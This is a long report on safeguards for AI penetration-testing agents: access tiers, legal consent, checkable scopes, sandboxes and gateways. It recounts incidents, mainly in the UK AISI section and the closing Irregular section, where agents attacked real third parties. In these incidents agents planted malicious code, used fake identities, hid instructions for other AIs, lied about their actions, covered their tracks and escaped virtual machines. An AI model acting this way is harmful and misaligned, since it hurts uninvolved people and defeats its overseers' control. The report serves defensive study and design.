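Anthropic began by choosing organisations itself. Project Glasswing's first partners, in April, included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The organisations Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code would cause catastrophic harm if an attacker compromised it, so a skilled tester with no such code to protect had no obvious way to get access. It estimated that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people.

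The US government then issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a widely available model on which Anthropic blocks dual-use security work. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported on 27 June that Anthropic was restoring Mythos to select organisations with the government's permission.

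In August, Anthropic explained its reasoning for a wider release in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), arguing that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 behind its own code-scanning product and began working with security companies to build it into theirs. The argument is sound for patches but weaker for scan results, because an intruder can use a detailed list of unrepaired flaws without ever prompting the model.

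The Cyber Verification Program took its present form in October, when Anthropic merged it with Glasswing. All three tiers include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but the safeguards differ by tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, imitation of attackers | Authorised attacks on critical systems, research into the most severe techniques |
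| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Testing firms, in-house red teams and government red teams | Organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individual researchers with Defense Access can now use a Mythos model, six months after Anthropic limited the first such model to a few dozen organisations. Specialized Access is much harder to get. Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and list the activities that Red Team Access would not allow. Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure, so running a power grid does not by itself qualify an applicant for Specialized Access.

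Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, adds that Red Team Access keeps real-time blocks on deploying ransomware and on testing high-risk safety systems. Anthropic acknowledges that permitted work can also trigger a mistaken block.

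Anthropic may also turn away an organisation that has described itself truthfully. In October, it listed among its considerations the legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria concern what might happen to the capabilities after Anthropic grants access, which it cannot judge from an applicant's honesty and skill alone.

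### Fewer blocks or a separate model

Anthropic varies the safeguards around the same models. OpenAI does this too, but it also trains separate models for its highest tier.

Adjusting the safeguards is simpler for the customer, who keeps the same model as the rest of the company. But in OpenAI's August test, removing the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed how many advanced requests it completed. A separately trained model can overcome the refusals that remain and gain new skills, but it may do worse at related tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol also did best on a hard exploit-writing test with a 300-step limit.

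The choice also affects security if an impostor gets into an account. With lighter screening, the model may still refuse the worst requests. A model trained to refuse less offers weaker protection, so the provider must rely more on its checks of the customer. OpenAI's extra conditions for GPT-6 Cyber are consistent with this.

The contrast between OpenAI's and Anthropic's access policies has weakened since May, when CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described OpenAI's path as more open, though still gated, and Anthropic's Mythos as tightly restricted. Anthropic now accepts applications from individuals for a tier that includes Mythos, while OpenAI withholds its strongest security model even from most of its Red customers.

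### Individuals and organisations

Both companies now reserve offensive work for organisations. In August, OpenAI announced that approved individuals could also get Red, but by November individuals could apply only for Blue, and the few who had Red held it by exception. Anthropic excludes individuals from both of its upper tiers.

A provider can check more about an organisation than about an individual. To get Red Team Access, an organisation must attest to background checks, company-domain accounts, devices under its control and limits on outgoing network traffic. A user's colleagues may also notice misuse, and an organisation usually has more to lose from a breach of contract.

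These rules disadvantage people who do the same work alone. Many independent researchers find flaws for bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of problems in their software. Defense Access lets them check whether a flaw is real, but not develop exploits as a testing firm can. Registering a company may not help, because Anthropic's route for small firms requires two testers. A company with only one could still qualify through a recent CVE credit in its name. A rule based on an applicant's record would admit some of these researchers, but the provider would then have to judge each person's trustworthiness without relying on an employer's controls.

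### Self-attestation and outside review

Software enforces some security conditions, while others depend on the customer's word. Anthropic's console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, and OpenAI verifies a customer's security setup before enabling GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic is extending technical enforcement to its lowest tier, Defense Access. Members can use API keys, which programs use to log in, only if the keys expire within seven days, and from 15 December they can't use them at all. Background checks are harder to enforce with software, and Anthropic asks organisations to attest to them.

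Outside evidence strengthens some of these claims. A listing with FIRST or CREST means another body has already examined the firm. For Specialized Access, Anthropic goes further and reviews every applicant in depth with the US government. A government may know things about an applicant that a private company does not, and it has a direct interest in who can attack a power grid. Its involvement also makes access depend on US policy, which matters most to foreign organisations. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad. Glasswing's existing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used.

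There is little public evidence on which checks work best. Neither company's programme rules include figures for how many applicants it rejected or how many approved customers later misused a model. Readers can compare how strict the requirements are, but not yet how they affect misuse.

### The security firm's application

The firm testing the clinic's booking site needs Anthropic's Red Team Access, since Defense Access does not cover penetration testing. Each tier initially covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so the firm must also register its testing as a managed service, naming a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

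Under the approval, the firm's own staff must operate the model, and the clinic may receive only finished work that those staff have reviewed. If the firm let the clinic's technicians question the model about its findings through a shared chat window, it would break the terms and could lose its access.

OpenAI's rules differ but lead to a similar arrangement. Daybreak Red permits tests on someone else's systems with the owner's explicit consent, but the ordinary programme excludes security services offered to outside customers. The firm would therefore have to join the partner programme, under which OpenAI lets approved partners use Blue or Red in their work for clients. Its members include IBM, Accenture and the testing company NCC Group.

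### What verification cannot show

In May, OpenAI wrote that wider access would require stronger confidence in who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Admission checks deal mainly with the user's identity, but the target and the system owner's permission change with every job, often long after the provider has approved the account.

A certified tester with a clean record can still mistype an address or keep testing after a contract has expired. A few may deliberately attack a target without permission. Red teams confirm their authority when they apply to Anthropic, but this is only a promise about future tests. Monitoring may catch an obvious violation, such as a request that names a well-known bank. It is much less likely to catch an attack on an obscure server, because the request would look the same if the owner had agreed.

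Both providers approve an organisation and let an administrator there decide which employees get access, so a provider may never have examined the person using the model. Anthropic's customers can add users up to the cap without a new application. In the upper tiers, added users must belong to the team named in the original application, and everyone must meet the tier's security requirements. This is practical for a firm that hires regularly, but the provider depends on the firm to vet its staff and remove access for those who leave.

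Account security reduces the risk that someone else will use an approved account. Hardware keys block most attempts to steal a login through a fake website, and short-lived API keys limit how long a stolen key works. Restricting access to registered internet addresses makes it harder to use stolen credentials from elsewhere. These measures help little if an approved employee lends a colleague an unlocked laptop, or if an intruder already controls that laptop, because the requests then come from the right account and network.

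Verification can also fail by locking out approved users. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user described being approved for Daybreak Blue, then losing access without explanation after a day of use. Another user reported the same problem. Two complaints are too few to show how common such errors are, but a defender who loses access during an incident needs another way to continue the work.

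### When Mythos Preview reached people without approval

The clearest known failure involved people who had never applied for access. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group on a private Discord channel reached Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, gives two causes. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location from information about the company's past practices. That information had leaked after hackers took it from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models.

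More than two weeks later, the group reportedly still had access and had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

Stricter checks on Glasswing's partners would not have prevented this, because the group came in through a supplier. A provider that restricts a model to approved customers therefore has to restrict its own contractors' access just as tightly and check every connection against the list of approved users. It also needs to detect use by anyone not on that list. The reported access lasted long enough for a real attacker to have searched a great deal of software for flaws.

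## Writing down which targets and actions are authorised

The provider's approval gives the security firm a model that will write exploits, but the clinic must give permission to use them on its booking site. Testers get that permission in writing before they start, because attacking a site without the owner's consent is usually a crime. When an agent does the testing, the operator also needs the terms in a form that software can compare with each tool call.

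### Consent in law

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and so obtaining information from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any machine connected to the internet. Intentionally damaging such a computer without authorisation by sending code is a separate offence.

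A person exceeds authorised access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this to areas of a computer that are off limits, such as particular files or databases. A tester with permission to attack the booking server could therefore break the law by opening a database on it that the permission excludes. The court left open whether a written limit can put a database off limits without a technical barrier, so the clinic has a clearer case if it uses both.

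The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies even if an attempt to gain unauthorised access fails or causes no damage. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised under section 17 if the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and does not have consent from anyone who is. Consent therefore has to come from the right person and cover the right kind of access. The clinic's web designer may know every password but have no power to agree to a test, and permission to scan a server does not extend to reading the records on it.

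Legislators wrote both laws with people in mind. The US offence depends on what a person intended and the UK one on what a person knew, and neither law makes clear who is liable when an agent picks a target its operator never considered. A written scope at least provides evidence of what the operator intended. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) advises customers to make sure the contract and insurance both explicitly cover the AI's autonomous actions.

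Some researchers look for flaws in systems without asking the owner, and US policy gives them limited protection. Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must work solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a state can still bring charges and the owner can still sue. The UK Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act without a defence for security research. An operator should therefore not let an agent treat good intentions as a substitute for the owner's consent.

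### Rules of engagement

Besides naming the targets, the owner and the testers agree how the test will proceed. These terms, called the rules of engagement, usually cover four subjects:

- **Methods:** which techniques the testers may use. A clinic might allow attempts to break into its site but forbid overloading it or sending fake emails to receptionists.
- **Hours:** when testing may happen, often at night or when an engineer is on hand to restart a crashed service.
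- **Contacts:** whom the testers call if something breaks, and whom the owner calls to ask whether an attack in progress is part of the test.
- **Stop conditions:** events that end the test at once, such as a failing service or signs that a real intruder is already inside.

When experienced testers find a gap in these terms, such as a server nobody mentioned, they ask the client. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls overnight with nobody watching, so the operator has to settle more questions beforehand. For example, few contracts for human testers specify whether the tester may open an account on a public website, but this can be the most important rule for an agent with internet access.

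A Cloud Security Alliance article recommends a list of destructive commands that the agent can never run, a rate limit on requests, an emergency stop button and human approval for anything ambiguous. It also recommends filters on outgoing traffic "to make it impossible for the AI to go out-of-scope". That claim is too strong, because a filter that lets the agent download tools from a code-sharing site may also let it attack somebody's project on that site. The article promotes AI testing and includes no trials of these measures.

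Stop conditions also need to be tested beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and ensure that operators can isolate systems when needed. Without such tests, an operator may discover only during an accident that the stop button closes the agent's chat window but leaves its scans running.

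### A scope that software can check

A contract might authorise testing of "the booking platform and associated systems". People could disagree about which systems count as associated, and software can't check a tool call against the phrase. The operator has to replace it with a list of targets, the actions allowed on each, an expiry time and a rule for anything the list leaves out.

The clinic's scope could look like this. The names and addresses are ones reserved for examples.

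```
authorised by:  clinic's head of IT, signed 4 December 2026
valid:          7 December 08:00 to 18 December 18:00
stop contact:   clinic's duty engineer, by phone

target:         staging copy
  host:         staging.booking.example
  address:      192.0.2.10
  owner:        clinic
  free:         scan, run exploit

target:         live site
  host:         www.booking.example
  address:      192.0.2.20
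  owner:        clinic
  approval:     scan, run exploit, change firewall rule
  hours:        22:00 to 05:00

forbidden:      pay.example (payment provider)
                overloading any system
                messages to staff or patients
internet:       download tools from the firm's own mirror only
stop if:        a patient's record appears, or bookings fail
anything else:  deny, and tell the test lead
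```

The checking software looks at the forbidden list first, then at the dates, the target, the action and the hours. A call that matches no entry falls under the default in the last line, which would put the payment provider out of bounds even without the forbidden list. The forbidden list guards against mistakes elsewhere in the file. If someone later adds a wide range of addresses that includes the provider, the ban still applies, and nobody can approve an exception by clicking a button.

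Suppose the agent asks to run its exploit on the staging copy at ten on a Tuesday morning. The host name resolves to the listed address, the dates are valid and the action is on the free list, so the call runs.

At 15:00 that day, the agent tries to run the same exploit on the live site while patients are booking appointments. The action needs approval and is permitted only from 22:00. The software denies the call without sending it to a reviewer, who might approve it in a hurry. If the agent tries again at 22:30, the software holds the call for a person's approval.

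The agent then discovers that the booking site uses a free software library written by a volunteer. It proposes sending the volunteer a "repair" with hidden attack code, which the clinic's server would install at its next update. This might well get the agent into the server that the clinic wants tested. But the library belongs to the volunteer and the scope doesn't list it, so the system denies the call by default. If the system allowed unlisted targets by default, the agent could attack a stranger without breaking any written rule.

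Software can reliably check a target's address against a list, but checking the action is harder because the software has to infer from a typed command whether the agent is scanning a server or breaking into it, and a long script may do both. One solution is to replace the general shell with a narrow tool that runs a named exploit against a named target. The operator also has to store the scope where the agent cannot edit it, and let only the person who signed it or a named deputy widen it.

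### When it is unclear who owns the target

The owner is often the hardest field to fill in correctly. Small organisations commonly rent space on a server that hosts many customers' websites at one address. The clinic can agree to a test of its own site, but the hosting company owns the server and the other sites belong to other customers. A scan of the whole address reaches all of those sites, and an exploit that takes control of the server exposes their data. For a shared server, the scope should name the website and permit only tests that stay within it, unless the hosting company also consents. Large cloud companies publish rules on which tests their customers may run without asking, and the operator has to copy those limits into the scope.

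Outside services cause a similar problem. Many sites use a content delivery network, a company whose machines answer visitors on the site's behalf. If the clinic uses one, traffic sent to its web address would reach that company first, so the firm would need the company's permission or a way to reach the clinic's own server directly. Web pages also send visitors to other sites, so the software has to check every new destination, not only the agent's starting address.

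Even a correct list can go out of date. Cloud companies reuse addresses, so if the clinic shuts down its staging copy on Wednesday, another customer's server may have the same address by Friday. Checking at each call that the name and address still match catches many such changes, and a call that fails the check should wait for a person. A name alone is weak evidence that a target is authorised. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes a test that was connected to the internet by mistake. The fictional target's name was also a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. A rule that the name must lead to an address inside the test network should have prevented this.

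Public registries help only a little, because they usually show which hosting company holds a block of addresses, not which customer uses a given address. A better check is to ask the supposed owner to place an agreed file on the site, which shows that they control it. A person still has to judge whether whoever controls the site has the authority to consent to the test. The agent's guess about who owns a target should be given no weight, as an incident in July 2026 showed.

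### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable AI models. In late July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, with each agent working in a virtual machine separated from the institute's other systems. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's.

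According to OpenAI, the prompt instructed the agents to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag, and it specified which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one agent's summary of the scope, which included three address ranges and excluded the agent's own part of the network, a support network and a logging server marked "DO NOT TOUCH".

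Every exclusion in that summary was therefore part of AISI's set-up. AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but it never told them what they could and could not do on the internet. The general instructions did encourage them to install any extra software they needed and to keep trying different methods if the first failed.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted outside the range on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

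| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words connected with the exercise, found a real project that it wrongly linked to its task, and tried to get malicious code into that project. It submitted the code as a proposed improvement, created fake accounts to vouch for it, and emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. It also planted hidden instructions meant for other people's AI coding tools.

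A member of the public who suspected malware opened the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access. After a public warning about the code, the agent denied the accusation, used a second account to support the denial, and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline from AISI's technical report.

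Agents in separate runs also affected each other. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. In its first unsanctioned action, GPT-5.6 Sol investigated whether a system in the range was contacting GitHub, using an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside internet services. In its second, it made a server containing exploit code reachable from the public internet. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

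The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team discovered it on the morning of 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes and found the malicious code. They stopped all related tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general monitoring because AISI had no tool built to watch the agents' actions as the test ran.

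With GitHub's help, AISI then removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted. It found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it. AISI also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for earlier incidents, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. Internet access had been standard in its cyber tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes, but no longer is.

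### What a fuller scope could have prevented

The security writer Bruce Schneier read the prompt that AISI published and concluded that the models had found loopholes, not broken rules (*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, 2026). AISI and OpenAI both describe the same actions as going beyond the scope of the test. They disagree because the prompt listed what was included and what was excluded, but didn't say whether anything else was allowed. The GitHub project was on neither list, so attacking it was a loophole if unlisted targets were allowed by default and a violation if they were forbidden. Under either reading, the project's maintainer had not consented, so a loophole in the prompt could not have authorised the attack.

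A list of exclusions without a default can also mislead an agent. When Järviniemi and colleagues later questioned models about the incident, the models took the maintainer's absence from the exclusion list as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise in under 1% of answers. No exclusion list can name every stranger on the internet, but a line denying everything not explicitly authorised removes the basis for this inference.

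The scope also needed a rule for internet use. AISI could have permitted downloads from named sites and forbidden the agents to open accounts, use other people's credentials, post anything, contact anyone or make a server public. Those prohibitions would have covered both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions and all four kinds of behaviour that AISI highlighted, including the fake accounts and the messages between agents. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models that had already had alignment training, which teaches them to behave as their developers intend. According to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, the technical report identifies the missing prohibitions as one of five possible contributing factors.

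If the scope defines its targets with a closed list of addresses, the agent does not have to decide which systems belong to the exercise. An instruction to attack only the exercise's systems would not have protected the maintainer, because the agent had already wrongly decided that the project was one of them.

In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt so that the challenge appeared to have no solution within the intended scope, a fault that better wording would not have corrected. AISI suspects that models are more likely to break the rules when a task is nearly impossible. An operator can reduce that risk by accepting "no permitted route found" as a valid result. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

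A rule in a prompt also works only if the agent follows it. In later replays of the incident, Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack even after researchers added an explicit order not to. Willison was most surprised that the agents had run without network restrictions, and thought the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that and the disabled classifiers. The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and AISI now holds that containment should not depend on the model obeying its limits. The operator therefore has to put the written scope both in the agent's instructions and in the settings for the software and network filters, which the agent cannot change.

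## Enforcing the limits with sandboxes and restricted credentials

The operator enforces the written scope by setting up the agent's environment so that forbidden actions fail even if the agent attempts them. Podala Narasimha designs every control on the assumption that an attacker already directs the agent, because a web page or log it reads may contain hidden instructions. Controls designed this way also stop an agent that tries to break a rule through its own bad judgement.

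Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of using an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain skills and access. Sandboxes and restricted credentials mainly limit the damage.

### What the agent can do and when it must ask

Codex's sandbox mode and approval policy are separate settings that work together. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that on a user's own computer, Codex can normally edit files and run commands in the project folder but has no network access. It must ask before it edits a file elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. The sandbox also covers every program that Codex starts, so the agent can't get around a limit by writing a script to do the forbidden step.

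An operator can change the sandbox and approval settings independently. With a read-only sandbox and no approval prompts, Codex can inspect a project unattended but can't change it. If the operator removes the sandbox but keeps approval prompts on, those prompts may be the only barrier left. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

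### Isolating files and processes

The lightest kind of sandbox uses operating system features to restrict one program. The operator chooses which folders the program may read or change and which requests it may make to the kernel, the core of the system that controls files, memory and devices. Codex uses this method on Mac and Linux computers. It also keeps its project settings folder read-only, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to loosen its own limits.

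This kind of isolation can stop an agent from deleting a colleague's work or reading a password file elsewhere on the disk. It is also fast. *Sandlock* (2026), a tool of this type, is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, because agents often run scripts that take less time than setting up a heavier sandbox.

A sandboxed agent can still damage anything in the folders it is allowed to change. Some common sandboxing tools, such as bubblewrap, also can't filter network traffic by destination, so the operator has to add that control elsewhere. The sandboxed program still shares a kernel with everything else on the computer, and a single kernel flaw could let it escape.

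### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network. But containers on one machine share the same kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one affects them all, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. Bad settings give a program an easier way to escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) put models in containers with deliberate weaknesses, such as unnecessary administrator rights. Large models had high success rates on weaknesses that a security professional could exploit in under half an hour.

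Two stronger methods separate the agent from the host's kernel. gVisor places a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and code that takes over that kernel must still break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host (*SideKernel*, 2026).

Anthropic rates both methods as excellent if the operator sets them up correctly, but warns of medium to high performance overhead. For many agents the overhead is small. In a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. A job that makes constant requests to the kernel would slow down more.

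The "excellent" rating looks optimistic for agents with strong security skills. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which the security company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine on a Linux computer. The model escaped, then did so again after the tester installed every available update, and a third time after the tester rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes the tester's conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine exposes too much software to attack, and that even a seemingly harmless feature such as a display adds to the exposure.

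The agent was told to escape, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would try it unprompted. The tester also used a general-purpose virtual machine, whereas cloud companies often run strangers' code in microVMs, which leave out most of the features of a general-purpose one. A microVM is therefore the better choice for a penetration-testing agent, but the operator still needs other barriers around it.

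### Outbound network rules

Outbound rules limit which machines the agent can contact. If the operator enforces them on separate equipment, they can still work after the agent escapes its container. The safest starting point is to block every destination except those the operator lists. OpenAI is less strict with its own coding agents, which can reach expected destinations automatically but need approval for unfamiliar ones.

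A network rule can identify a destination by name or by numerical address. Names are easier to maintain because outside services often change their addresses, but whoever controls a name can point it at a machine inside the operator's own network. Codex blocks names that lead to private addresses. OpenAI warns that this check reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. For cases where attackers may manipulate names, it advises adding controls at a lower level of the network.

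A permitted destination can provide a way out of the sandbox. For example, the agent has to contact the model provider, so anything it reads may be sent there in the conversation. A service that downloads software for the agent may be able to contact the whole internet, and an agent that takes control of the service gains the same access.

Outbound rules on the agent's machine also don't cover the agent's target. Once an exploit works on the clinic's staging server, the agent can run code there and use that server's connections, so the security firm has to apply outbound rules to the staging server too.

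Podala Narasimha recommends a broader test, which Simon Willison popularised and Meta turned into a rule. An agent can usually do serious harm only if it reads untrusted material, has access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and can communicate externally or change something. Removing any one of these greatly limits the damage. A penetration-testing agent has to read hostile pages and change its target, so access to sensitive data or powerful actions is usually the easiest to remove.

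### Credentials for one task

A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. An agent that uses an engineer's personal login can do whatever the engineer can. Podala Narasimha instead gives each agent its own identity and short-lived tokens that only one service accepts. When the agent works for a particular user, the service allows only actions that both the user and the agent have permission to take. A stolen token works only briefly and on one service. Until the token expires, though, the agent can misuse any access the token grants.

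Keeping the secret outside the sandbox is safer still. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder. A proxy outside it relays the agent's traffic, inserting the real secret into requests to approved hosts and removing it from the replies. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it prepares the environment, then deletes them before the agent starts work. In both cases the agent can't leak the secret because it never has it. With a proxy, however, the agent can still send a harmful request to an approved host, and the proxy will add the secret to it.

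These methods don't restrict credentials that the agent finds, such as a password for the live patient database left in the staging copy's settings file. The firm's outbound rules therefore have to block connections to that database from both the agent and the staging server it has broken into.

### A gateway for tool calls

The software that compares each tool call with the scope can run in a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. Network rules can identify the agent's traffic to the clinic's live site but usually can't distinguish a page request from an attack. A gateway receives the whole call and can hold doubtful calls for a person or an automated reviewer.

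The limits hold only if every action passes through the gateway that checks it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials, and the agent has no direct route to the systems it manages. Those systems repeat the most important checks, so a call that bypasses the gateway with a stolen token can still fail. The rules don't prevent the agent from using a permitted action unwisely. For example, it may restart a service and make an outage worse.

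The gateway also needs protection from the agent. If both run in the same virtual machine, an agent that takes control of the machine can rewrite the rules and the logs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts them in separate virtual machines and uses processor security features to isolate each from the other and from the host. Even an agent with full control of its own machine then can't change the policy, read the stored credentials or alter the log. The prototype slowed file operations and short network messages by less than 15%, but it cut network bandwidth by half or more.

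Airlock depends on specialised hardware and modified firmware. An operator without them can get part of the benefit by running the gateway on a separate physical machine. Neither arrangement prevents an agent from misusing a remote service that the policy allows.

### What penetration tests of agent products found

Commercial products have gone into use without several of these layers. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, report two tests their team at IBM Research ran in 2025.

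The first product was an agent that fixed bugs in code on GitHub. Anyone who could file a bug report could hide instructions in it that were visible to the agent but not on the web page. The developers had restricted the agent to a list of approved commands, but some of those commands could start other programs. The testers used this to run their own code in the agent's container. From there they could connect to an outside server and reach internal storage that held copies of other repositories.

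The second product let customers build agents and ran their code in a container with no restrictions on outbound connections. The container held certificates and details of internal services. Files also carried over between sessions, so one customer might have been able to see another's data.

The first product's developers reasoned that a user who tagged a bug report for the agent consented to everything the agent then did, even though the user couldn't see the hidden instructions. They also relied on the company's existing cloud security, but its monitoring did not flag the agent's malicious activity because the traffic came from a trusted internal service.

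Two tests are too few to show how common such faults are, and the testers worked faster on the first product because they had its source code. Still, the faults were basic. A rule restricting outbound connections would have blocked the one to the testers' server, and a fresh container for each session would have kept customers' files apart. Eykholt and colleagues recommend restricting outbound connections, strengthening isolation, and removing unnecessary tools and secrets from the container.

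They also examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its main session ran outside a sandbox by default, and the agent could change its own configuration. OpenClaw offered detailed allowlists, but the rules applied at several levels with a complicated order of priority. An operator could easily write a rule that did something other than intended, and an audit might miss the mistake because the rule itself was valid.

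### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

In 2026, similar gaps in isolation let advanced models into real organisations' systems during security tests. Several of these tests came from Irregular, which builds security evaluations for AI developers. Each was a capture-the-flag challenge against a fictional target, and the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access.

The connection was in fact open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. Neither company knew about the fault while the tests were running. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also calls the internet access unintentional and acknowledges that some models attacked real systems. The prompts in Anthropic's cases didn't specify which systems were in scope, and the models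 ran without their cyber safeguards, as in AISI's tests.

Anthropic eventually found four incidents across seven runs, after searching its stored transcripts.

| Claude model | What it did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6, one run | Attacked a real target after it was unable to abandon its task | Gained access to third parties' systems |
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a real company whose domain matched the fictional target's name | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records |
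| Mythos 5, one run | Published malicious code on PyPI, the main public source of Python software | 15 real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model, one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets when it could not reach the fictional one | Broke into one company's application, then stopped on realising that the company was real |

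The OpenAI model that broke into a real website because of a matching name was also taking one of Irregular's tests. It found credentials and used them to operate the site. According to OpenAI, the model didn't have to escape a sandbox or exploit an unknown flaw, because the connection was already open.

#### How the models treated signs that the setting was real

In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were offline and had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now saw two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model dismisses or misreads evidence that its surroundings are real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

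The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the setting was simulated, partly because the systems' date was 2026. When Anthropic showed individual tool results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

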